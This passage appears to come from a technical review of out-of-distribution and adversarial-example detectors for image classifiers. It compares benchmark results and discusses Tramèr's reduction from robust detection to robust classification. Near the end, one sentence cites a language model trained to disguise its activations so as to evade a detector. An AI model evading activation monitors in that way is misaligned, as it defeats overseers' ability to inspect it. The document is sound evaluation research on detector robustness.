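Researchers who propose a detector usually choose the network, data and rival methods used to test it. Independent benchmarks remove much of that freedom. These benchmarks are now fairly thorough for OOD images, and sensitivity-based detectors have done worse on them than in the original papers.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same trained network, normal and abnormal inputs, and rule for setting the threshold for both detectors, and it does not tune either one on the abnormal test inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites several earlier papers that chose their settings using the test images. Its own benchmark reserves separate abnormal images for tuning, drawn from classes that do not appear in the test.

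Tuning on the test data favours detectors with many settings to choose from. Suppose a useless detector has 20 possible settings, and the measured AUROC of each varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.04. If those errors are independent, the best setting will score about 0.57. This can inflate the score of a sensitivity detector, which may have a layer, a noise level and a steepness to choose, but not that of maximum softmax probability, which has nothing to tune.

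These precautions show which detector is better, but not whether the sensitivity profile contains information that the confidence lacks. That requires comparing abnormal inputs with normal inputs *of the same confidence*. Suppose a network is confident on 90% of normal inputs and 30% of abnormal ones, and unsure on the rest. In random pairs of one normal and one abnormal input, the abnormal input has the lower confidence 63% of the time, the higher 3%, and the same 34%. A detector that uses only confidence therefore has an AUROC of 0.63 + 0.34/2 = 0.80. A gradient score that only duplicates the confidence would also reach 0.80, but it would do no better than chance on the tied pairs. Another score might have an overall AUROC of only 0.70 and still rank 70% of the tied pairs correctly. Using that score to break ties would raise the AUROC to 0.63 + 0.34 × 0.70 = 0.87, so it would be more useful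 to add than the gradient score, despite its lower AUROC on its own.

With real data, one would sort the inputs into narrow confidence bands and compute the AUROC within each. It would be wise to match on energy as well as maximum probability. Otherwise the profile's AUROC could partly reflect the size of the logits, which a confidence-based detector can already use.

### How close anyone has come to matching confidence

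Nobody seems to have run this test in full on a sensitivity detector. For attacks, the closest is the ML-LOO experiment with mixed-confidence Carlini–Wagner images, on which the detector reached an AUROC of 0.84. That is encouraging, but the attacked images only roughly matched natural ones in confidence, and the results do not include a plain confidence threshold's score on them.

In a related test on OOD inputs, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared OOD images separately with normal images that the network classified correctly and with those it misclassified. Misclassified images tend to have low confidence, so they are harder to distinguish from OOD images by confidence. The table gives the average AUROC over 56 ImageNet networks for maximum softmax probability and for two detectors that use activations, KNN and GRAM. GRAM checks statistics of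 the activations throughout the network.

| Detector | OOD against correctly classified | OOD against misclassified | Misclassified against correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| KNN | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Maximum softmax probability loses most of its ability to detect OOD images when the normal images are ones the network misclassifies. GRAM loses none, and it cannot distinguish the network's mistakes from its correct answers at all. This is good evidence that activations contain information that confidence lacks. However, the comparison doesn't fully control for confidence, because the network's confidence still varies across misclassified images and may be higher or lower than on the OOD images. It also provides little evidence about sensitivity, since neither KNN nor GRAM measures what the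 network's answer depends on.

### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD divides OOD images into *near* and *far*. For CIFAR-10, near-OOD images show other objects, such as apples and bottles, while far-OOD images are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped the datasets by how difficult they were for detectors.

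The table shows near-OOD AUROC followed by far-OOD AUROC. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The networks were ResNet-18s, except for a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
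| GradNorm | 0.549 / 0.576 | 0.701 / 0.691 | 0.728 / 0.843 | 0.730 / 0.903 |
| KNN | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |

GradNorm beats the confidence scores in only one of the eight comparisons, far-OOD on ImageNet, which is close to its original setting. Its lead over the energy score there is less than 0.01. On near-OOD images, it trails maximum softmax probability in every comparison, and on CIFAR-10 it is barely better than chance.

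The CIFAR-10 result is odd because Igoe and colleagues had measured 0.913 and 0.995 for GradNorm on a different CIFAR-10 network, with digits and house numbers as OOD data. The reason may be that GradNorm multiplies the output's distance from uniform by the size of the feature vector. With ten classes, the distance is 1.78 at a confidence of 0.99 and 1.4 at a confidence of 0.8. An OOD image with a confidence of 0.8 therefore gets a higher score than a normal one with a confidence of 0.99 if its features are 28% larger. Confidence alone works well on the OpenOOD network, so the feature size must be what makes the product a poor detector there. Two networks trained for the same task can evidently differ in whether OOD images have larger or smaller features than normal ones.

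The comparison between energy and maximum softmax probability also depends on the data. *RankOOD* (2025) reports results for each dataset, and their averages match those for ImageNet-200 above. Energy's small lead on far-OOD images comes entirely from textures, where it scores 0.908 and maximum softmax probability scores 0.884. The two methods score almost the same on the other two far-OOD sets.

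Zhang and colleagues did not test neuron activation coverage. Liu and colleagues, who invented it, used the OpenOOD setup and reported average far-OOD AUROCs of 0.946 on CIFAR-10 and 0.870 on CIFAR-100, clearly above every row in the table. Their near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, 0.909, is almost the same as KNN's. These are the best results for any sensitivity-based detector under this protocol, but they come from the method's inventors, and the method did badly in an independent test on medical images (below).

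Detectors also have to handle normal images that look unusual. OpenOOD's *full-spectrum* test adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected ImageNet pictures to the normal class, because a blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog. Most detectors' near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 0.10. GradNorm's scores fell less than those of maximum softmax probability and overtook them, reaching 0.627 against 0.608 on near-OOD images and 0.835 against 0.723 on far-OOD ones. Restyling an image presumably lowers the network's confidence, so a confidence threshold flags it even though it belongs to a known class. Both detectors still performed poorly on near-OOD images.

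### The training recipe changes the ranking

GradNorm's lead in the full-spectrum test depends on how the network was trained. When Zhang and colleagues used a network trained with PixMix, which alters the training images, GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.835 to 0.700, and the AUROC of maximum softmax probability rose slightly to 0.735.

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet and differing only in training method. The methods included various ways of altering the training images, adversarial training, and contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image. The eight OOD datasets ranged from near-OOD images to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

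The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The interaction between detector and recipe explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. A detector's AUROC on one network therefore poorly predicts its AUROC on another trained with a different recipe, even when both have the same architecture and training data.

GradNorm and DICE were among the weaker detectors, and both did best, or nearly best, on the network with the original ResNet-50 training. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers developed many detectors on networks trained this way and tuned them to those networks' peculiarities. Modern training methods that blend images or smooth their labels compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, which would hurt a detector that relies on the absolute size of features.

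Krumpl and colleagues found that average OOD detection improved with network accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original training recipe, and then declined slightly. For networks with heavily modified training, they recommend detectors based on distances or statistical summaries. GRAM ranked second overall in their study, though it had been one of the weakest detectors in OpenOOD, with a near-OOD AUROC of 0.617 on ImageNet. The extra digit and synthetic datasets may explain part of that difference.

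### The invisible gorilla effect

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an abnormal object, or artefact, is hard to detect, most OOD detectors do better if it resembles the region that the network uses for its task. This is similar to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

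In their main experiment, they trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors could flag photographs that contained these objects. Because lesions are reddish, red ink counted as similar to them and green, purple or black ink as dissimilar. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC 31.5% higher on red ink than on black ink.

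Photographs with red ink might differ from those with black ink in ways other than colour, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts and changed nothing else. Most detectors still did worse on the dissimilar colours. The researchers also changed the region's brightness in chest X-rays. The heart is normally bright in these images, and the Mahalanobis detector was better at finding small bright squares than dark ones. Dark squares became easier to find after the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained the networks.

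In the full study, Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors with 3,795 combinations of settings, on seven benchmarks and three network architectures. They divided most of the detectors into confidence-based ones, which use the network's output or second-to-last layer, and feature-based ones, which use earlier layers. The average AUROC fell by 0.071 from similar to dissimilar artefacts for feature-based detectors and by 0.015 for confidence-based ones.

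| Family | Ink, similar | Ink, dissimilar | Charts, similar | Charts, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based (17 detectors) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Confidence-based (13 detectors) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

On colour charts, feature-based and confidence-based detectors both lose about 0.02. The large loss for feature-based detectors comes almost entirely from ink, and on dissimilar ink they perform worse than the confidence-based ones. The confidence-based detectors are fairly steady on charts, but this is because they detect charts poorly in every colour.

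Anthony and colleagues trace the effect to how the Mahalanobis distance weights directions in activation space. It divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance of normal data in that direction. A shift of 3 units adds 9 to the squared distance if the variance is 1, but only 1 if the variance is 9. The directions that distinguished red from black ink tended to have high variance (rank correlation 0.47), so the detector gave them less weight. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions reduced the gap for several feature-based detectors. Varying the colours of the training images was much less reliable.

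Their two families do not match the distinction between confidence and sensitivity. The confidence-based family contains GradNorm, DICE, GAIA-A (a version of the detector that counts abnormal attributions) and GradOrth, which projects gradients. Neuron activation coverage is in the feature-based family. Here are their separate results:

| Detector | Ink, similar | Ink, dissimilar | Charts, similar | Charts, dissimilar |
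|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| GradNorm | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GradOrth | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| DICE | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| GAIA-A | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Neuron activation coverage | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

GradNorm did much better than maximum softmax probability on charts, but this is not evidence that gradients help. The lesion classifier has two classes, so the output's distance from uniform ranks images exactly as the maximum probability does. If GradNorm used the last layer, as its inventors recommend, its whole advantage came from the size of the features, as expected from the critique of gradient scores. Coverage did worse than chance on ink, so it usually rated inked photographs as more normal than clean ones.

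All these figures are optimistic, because Anthony and colleagues report each detector's result at the setting that did best on the test. They show that the choice of layer alone can reverse the effect for the Mahalanobis distance. Two of their benchmarks, which use photographs of pills and metal nuts, contain only 18 and 16 abnormal images. With so few, the AUROC of a chance-level detector has a standard error of about 0.08, and averaging over 25 trained networks doesn't reduce it much because the abnormal images stay the same.

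### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on photographs with purple ink beside the lesion and 9 points lower on those with black ink, so a good detector should not ignore the ink in this case. But detecting unusual inputs and detecting wrong answers are different tasks, and sensitivity-based and confidence-based detectors have different strengths.

*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024), an earlier comparison on medical images, found that feature-based detectors identified OOD inputs better than confidence-based ones, partly because artefacts do not always make a network less certain and can even produce confident predictions. Confidence-based detectors were better at identifying the network's mistakes. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a comparison that included medical images, found that some methods'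 performance varied drastically from one OOD task to another.

Anthony and Kamnitsas add that a feature-based detector can reduce the accuracy of the remaining predictions if the artefacts it detects don't make the network less accurate. Suppose a clinic has 900 normal images, which its network classifies with 80% accuracy, and 100 images with a ruler in view, which it classifies with 90% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 81%. A perfect ruler detector would discard those 100 images and lower accuracy to 80%. If half of the 100 least confident predictions are wrong, discarding those instead would raise accuracy to about 84%.

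Sensitivity could in principle serve both aims, because a sensitivity profile reflects only the oddities in an input that affect the network's output. None of these comparisons tested this directly.

### Cost, access and delay

Few detectors need less computation than confidence scores. The times in the table come from different computers and networks, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

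| Detector | Access needed | Extra computation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, entropy | Output probabilities | Almost none | Negligible |
| Energy | Logits | Almost none | Negligible |
| GradNorm at the last layer | Probabilities and last-layer activations | Two sums | Negligible |
| DICE | Last-layer activations and weights | One more multiplication by the last layer | Negligible |
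| Neuron activation coverage | Activations, gradients and about 1,000 training images | Part of a backward pass | 40 seconds for a whole ImageNet test with one block, 70 with three |
| Leave-one-out on pixels | Output probabilities | 3,072 forward passes for a CIFAR-10 image | Up to about 3,000 times the classifier's own |
| Effective path, ResNet-50 | All activations and weights | A trace back through the network | 68 seconds per image, or 0.8 for the last few layers |
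| Functional attribution | Weights and a trusted set | 250 to 2,000 jittered networks | 0.015 to 0.12 seconds per image, 12 to 26 per prompt |
| Explanation shift | The model and a sample of old data | Shapley values for every row | Until a whole batch has arrived |

Sensitivity-based detectors are not always slow, as GradNorm and DICE show, and some detectors that use only activations need a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues found that KNN, which searches stored training features, could take orders of magnitude longer than maximum softmax probability.

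Access to the model may be the harder constraint. A customer who gets only probabilities from a hosted model can compute the entropy but not the energy, which needs the logits. Of the sensitivity methods in the table, only leave-one-out would work for this customer, and it requires thousands of queries per image.

### When attacks are rare

The earlier base-rate example had 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs. If there are 100 attacks among a million inputs instead, a detector that catches 95% of them at a 5% false-positive rate raises 95 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only 0.19% of its alarms are correct. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take a person more than 800 hours.

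The same calculation in odds shows what would help. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate:

$$\frac{100}{999{,}900} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx \frac{1}{526}$$

Raising the true-positive rate from 95% to 100% would barely change the result. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one normal input in 10,500, for half the alarms to be correct.

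Standard benchmarks have too few normal images to measure such a low false-positive rate reliably. OpenOOD's ImageNet test has 45,000, so a detector with that rate would flag about four of them. Many of the attack experiments use only 1,000 and would probably produce no false alarms. An operator therefore can't tell from an AUROC of 0.99 whether a detector is usable when attacks are this rare.

A second detector could check the inputs that the first one flags. Suppose it catches 80% of the flagged attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of the flagged normal inputs. That leaves 76 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so 13% of the alarms are correct. But the second detector has to achieve those rates on the flagged inputs, not on ordinary ones. If the first detector flags low confidence, every normal input that reaches the second will also have low confidence. A sensitivity score that mostly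 tracks confidence would then barely separate attacks from normal inputs, even if it separated them very well when used alone.

### Combining the two signals

The best evidence for combining signals comes from ImageNet, where Igoe and colleagues found that multiplying energy by the size of the features improved on energy alone. On digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, the same multiplication lowered the average AUROC from 0.910 to 0.896. They suggest that the output may be enough for easy classification tasks, while harder tasks, where large networks tend to be overconfident, also need information from the features. In Krumpl and colleagues' ranking, four of the top detectors (SCALE, NNGuide, ASH and fDBD) combine the output with the second-to-last layer, but the results of several varied a lot between training recipes.

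Those results concern activations. For sensitivity, the strongest evidence is the coverage experiment on ImageNet, where combining activation, gradient and deviation worked far better than combining any two of them. PASA's combination of logits and attributions also beat either one alone on ImageNet, though its lead over output-only detectors was less convincing. However, Johnston and colleagues found that simply joining activation and attribution profiles in language models gave no improvement.

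Multiplying the scores lets a bad one ruin a good one, as GradNorm's CIFAR-10 result shows. It would be safer to convert each score to a percentile among normal inputs and flag an input if either percentile is extreme. If each detector had a 0.5% false-positive rate, the combined rate would be at most 1%, so a fair comparison would be with the confidence score alone at 1%. The sensitivity profile would be worth adding if the combination caught more abnormal inputs at that rate. Once both scores exist, this comparison takes hardly any extra computation, so papers that propose a sensitivity detector could easily include it.

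## What detection claims mean when the attacker knows the detector

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from *fixed attacks*, where researchers attack the classifier alone and then check whether the detector flags the results. In an *adaptive* test, the attacker also knows the detector and looks for inputs that the classifier mislabels and the detector doesn't flag.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

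Suppose an attacker may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, which is eight brightness levels in either direction. That allows about $10^{3780}$ images. A fixed attack picks one without regard to the detector. Even if the detector flags that image and 99.9% of the others that fool the classifier, an adaptive attacker needs only one from the remaining 0.1%. A security claim must hold for the worst image in the permitted range, but a test with a fixed attack only measures how the detector handles that attack's typical output. Many earlier detectors did well on fixed attacks and then failed when researchers designed attacks to fool both the detector and the classifier.

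An adaptive test can also mislead, because the attack may fail to find evading inputs that exist. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) describes an MNIST detector that reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks while flagging at most 20% of clean digits. The attacks could change a digit by a Euclidean distance of up to 8.9, much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest one of a different class. An attacker allowed changes that large should be able to reduce any detector to chance, so the reported rates reflect weak attacks more than a strong detector.

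### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr's main result can be used to judge such claims without running a stronger attack. He treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is *robust with detection* at distance $\epsilon$ on a clean image $x$ with correct label $y$ if it labels $x$ as $y$ and also labels as $y$ or rejects each image within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

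From any such system one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an image that it accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

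To see why this works, suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must succeed, because the original image $x$ is itself within reach and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ instead, but then

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

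so $x'$ is also in the region where every accepted image has the correct label.

A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the clean image is at 0 and $\epsilon$ is 8. The detector accepts everything up to 3 with the correct label and rejects everything between 3 and 8. If the attacker moves the image to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, where every accepted point has the correct label. If the attacker moves it to 5, the search covers 1 to 9 and might return the point at 9, which is outside the detector's guarantee.

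Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

The reverse also holds. A classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a detector robust at $\epsilon$, by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within $\epsilon/2$. But this detector also rejects many clean images, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

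### What "nearly" leaves open

The search in step 2 is impractical for a real network, so the result doesn't provide a usable classifier. In principle, robust detection could be feasible even if robust classification requires too much computing power. Tramèr doubts that this explains the reported detection rates. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and the evidence suggests that data limits robust classifiers more than computation does. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked images can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but the classifier still makes errors on new images.

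The factor of two is a real advantage for detection, and it also appears in *certified* defences, whose robust accuracy is mathematically proven. Tramèr compares a detector that has 37% certified robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 with a classifier that has 39% at 4/255. At twice those budgets, the detector has 32% and the classifier 33%.

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it, so the result does not apply to patches. It also does not cover attacks with no size limit, such as the altered phishing pages, or OOD inputs that nobody has attacked. The result concerns an attacker who can find any weakness in the permitted range, so a detector that fails by this standard may still catch attackers who don't know it exists.

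### Translating a claim at 8/255

Papers seldom report robust accuracy with detection, but Tramèr gives a lower bound that uses more common figures:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate} - \text{clean error}$$

The false-negative rate is the share of attacks missed, and the clean error is the share of unaltered images the classifier mislabels. The bound is pessimistic because it counts an image twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector flags it. Calculating the bound requires the detector's false-negative and false-positive rates at the same threshold, so an AUROC alone is not enough.

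The table applies the bound to three hypothetical claims about attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, for a classifier with 95% clean accuracy.

| Attacks caught | Clean images flagged | Implied classifier accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | at least 93% |
| 95% | 5% | at least 85% |
| 80% | 5% | at least 70% |

The best classifier that Tramèr used for comparison had about 79% accuracy at 4/255, so either of the first two claims would have implied a breakthrough in 2021. Classifiers have improved since then, and the best result on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of accuracy under AutoAttack, is 73.7% at 8/255, from a model with 93.7% clean accuracy. RobustBench gives no results at 4/255, but a smaller budget can't make the attacker stronger, so this model's accuracy there must lie between those two figures, whose midpoint is 84%. A claim of 95% caught at 5% false positives would therefore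 imply a classifier close to the current record, while 99% at 1% would require one that loses almost no accuracy under attack.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with a model trained on 300 million synthetic images. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), none of the 98 robust models on this leaderboard is more recent. A detector that used only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and implied a similar classifier would still be remarkable, because the construction adds no data.

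Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that accuracy at 8/255 would level off near 90% however large the models and datasets became, which also gives a rough ceiling for larger budgets. In a small study, people also scored about 90%, because the attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that its original label no longer fitted. A claim of 95% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that outperforms people at 8/255. Some of PASA's tests used budgets of up to 64/255, where high detection rates on fixed attacks are even less informative about the worst case.

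Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than any then known. They include several that later papers compared their own detectors against. The Mahalanobis detector's published rates for perturbations of 20/255 on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy at 10/255, where the best known classifier had 59%. LID's rates on MNIST implied 99% accuracy, while the best known classifier had 72%. Most of the 12 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and none had claimed an advance in classification.

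One of the two exceptions was the attribution-based detector of Jha and colleagues. Its detection and false-positive rates at 2/255 on ImageNet implied at least 30% accuracy at 1/255, well below the 55% that classifiers had reached. It was an exception because it caught too few attacks and flagged too many clean images to imply a surprisingly high accuracy, not because it was more robust than the others.

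### Signature-guided training

Two detectors published in 2026 were tested from the start against attackers who knew about them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the *verifier*, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the correct label from images altered to mislead both networks. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the class the classifier chose.

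The training images also imitate *activation signatures*. Each class's signature consists of up to 256 activations that best distinguish genuine members of the class from attacked images aimed at it. The signatures are used only during training, so the finished detector needs one extra forward pass.

The table shows the results for detector-aware attacks. The PGD attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the Carlini–Wagner attacks could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3.

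| Dataset | Clean images flagged | PGD attacks caught | Carlini–Wagner attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 42.8% | 4.4% |
| House numbers | 5.1% | 43.1% | 5.5% |
| STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) | 5.3% | 48.7% | 62.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged Carlini–Wagner images slightly less often than clean ones, even though its AUROC on them was 0.65. The verifier was trained only on the type of change PGD produces, and its protection did not extend to Carlini–Wagner attacks.

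The other detectors in the comparison did far worse. When the attacker targeted each one directly with PGD on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.03 for maximum softmax probability, 0.02 for energy, 0.01 for a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and 0.03 for a logistic regression on activations. At least 98% of the attacks evaded each detector, and the detectors almost always scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

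The verifier's advantage comes from training on detector-aware attacks. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, removing that training lowered the verifier's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.01. Removing the signatures raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83 and the share of PGD attacks caught from 43% to 49%, but made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, 5.6% false positives, 57.2% missed attacks and 7.0% clean error add up to about 70%, so by Tramèr's bound the result implies a robust accuracy with detection of at least 30%. The claim is plausible, because the implied classifier at 4/255 is far below the record. The true robust accuracy could be lower than 30%, because each attack aimed at a class chosen in advance, and an attacker who would accept any wrong class could pick the easiest.

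The case for using the system is less clear. RobustBench lists a single classifier with the same architecture, ResNet-18, that correctly labels 52.5% of attacked images at 8/255 without rejecting any. The verifier system succeeds on at most about 42% of attacked images, even if every rejection counts as a success. It accepts and correctly labels at least 87% of clean images, compared with 85.7% for the RobustBench classifier. The comparison is not exact, because the attacks differ and the verifier trained on only half of the training images. Still, it fits Tramèr's argument that a robust detector is about as hard to build as a robust classifier.

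### GraphRectify

Methods that read a network's internals stop working when the operator replaces the network, and the other detector addresses this problem. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) found in *GraphRectify* that an activation detector moved to a new classifier without adaptation had an average AUROC of 0.30, which is worse than chance.

GraphRectify summarises the activations at four depths of the network, links the summaries by similarity, and classifies the resulting graph as clean or attacked. When the network is replaced, GraphRectify keeps the detector and trains small components that translate the new network's activations into the form the detector takes as input. The old network has to keep running alongside the new one.

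The tests used detector-aware attacks at 8/255 on the same three datasets. GraphRectify's average AUROC was 0.877, versus 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. The gain was largest when the new network had a different type of architecture. With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch worked better.

The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate on clean images, so it gives no detection rate at a known false-positive rate. It does report that 70.8% of the detector's decisions were correct at a fixed threshold. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 58.4%. A detector that catches 47% of attacks at 5% false positives would have about that sum, and so would one that catches 92% at 50%. Of these two rates, Tramèr's bound uses only the sum. With an average clean error of 15%, the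 bound gives a robust accuracy with detection of at least 27%, averaged over the three datasets.

Even these modest figures may be too high. The one-step attack gave the lowest AUROC, 0.836, while the 100-step attack gave 0.912. An attacker with 100 steps should be able to do at least as well as one with a single step, so the longer attack probably searched badly. GraphRectify was also trained only on attacks on the classifier, without the detector-aware training on which the verifier's results depended. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was still 0.915, while that of the logistic regression on activations in the other paper fell to 0.03. The graph may be a better detector, but weaker attacks could also explain much of the gap. Vashagh and Razavi-Far themselves call for tests with stronger adaptive attacks.

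### Whether attributions are harder to imitate

Neither of these detectors measures which input features the classifier's output depends on. Using attributions might constrain an informed attacker more. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs but 3,072 pixel attributions, and the attacker has only 3,072 pixel values to adjust. An attacker who has to match only the outputs can still change the pixels in many ways, but having to match every attribution exactly might leave no freedom. The adaptive attacks on PASA give this argument some support, because imitating attributions made them much slower, though detection still got much worse.

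But no detector can use an exact match as its test, because normal images of the same class have very different profiles, and a detector with few false alarms has to accept nearly all of them. When a detector reduces the profile to one or two numbers, as PASA does, the attacker has to satisfy only one or two constraints instead of 3,072. Keeping the whole profile would restrict the attacker more, but how much more depends on how similar normal profiles are to each other.

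Attributions are also not independent evidence about the image, because they are calculated from the same network as the answer. An attacker who has the network can calculate them too, so an attack is still possible, though it takes more work. The results on activations suggest that using more of the network's internals does not necessarily help much. The simplified Mahalanobis distance uses far more numbers than maximum softmax probability, but on CIFAR-10 every attack evaded it.

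Some attribution methods are also hard to attack because their output changes in jumps when the image changes smoothly. An effective path, for example, is a set of yes-or-no entries. Standard attacks may fail against a detector that uses one because they rely on a score that changes smoothly, and that failure could be mistaken for robustness even if many images would evade the detector. Keenan and colleagues' near-perfect result on a language model trained to disguise its activations calls for similar caution, because the model was trained to evade a different detector.

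Tramèr's theorem also applies to detectors that use attributions. If attributions made detection robust at 8/255, adding the slow search would turn the detector into a classifier robust at 4/255. A claim of such detection against informed attackers is therefore also a claim about classification, which readers can compare with the leaderboard.
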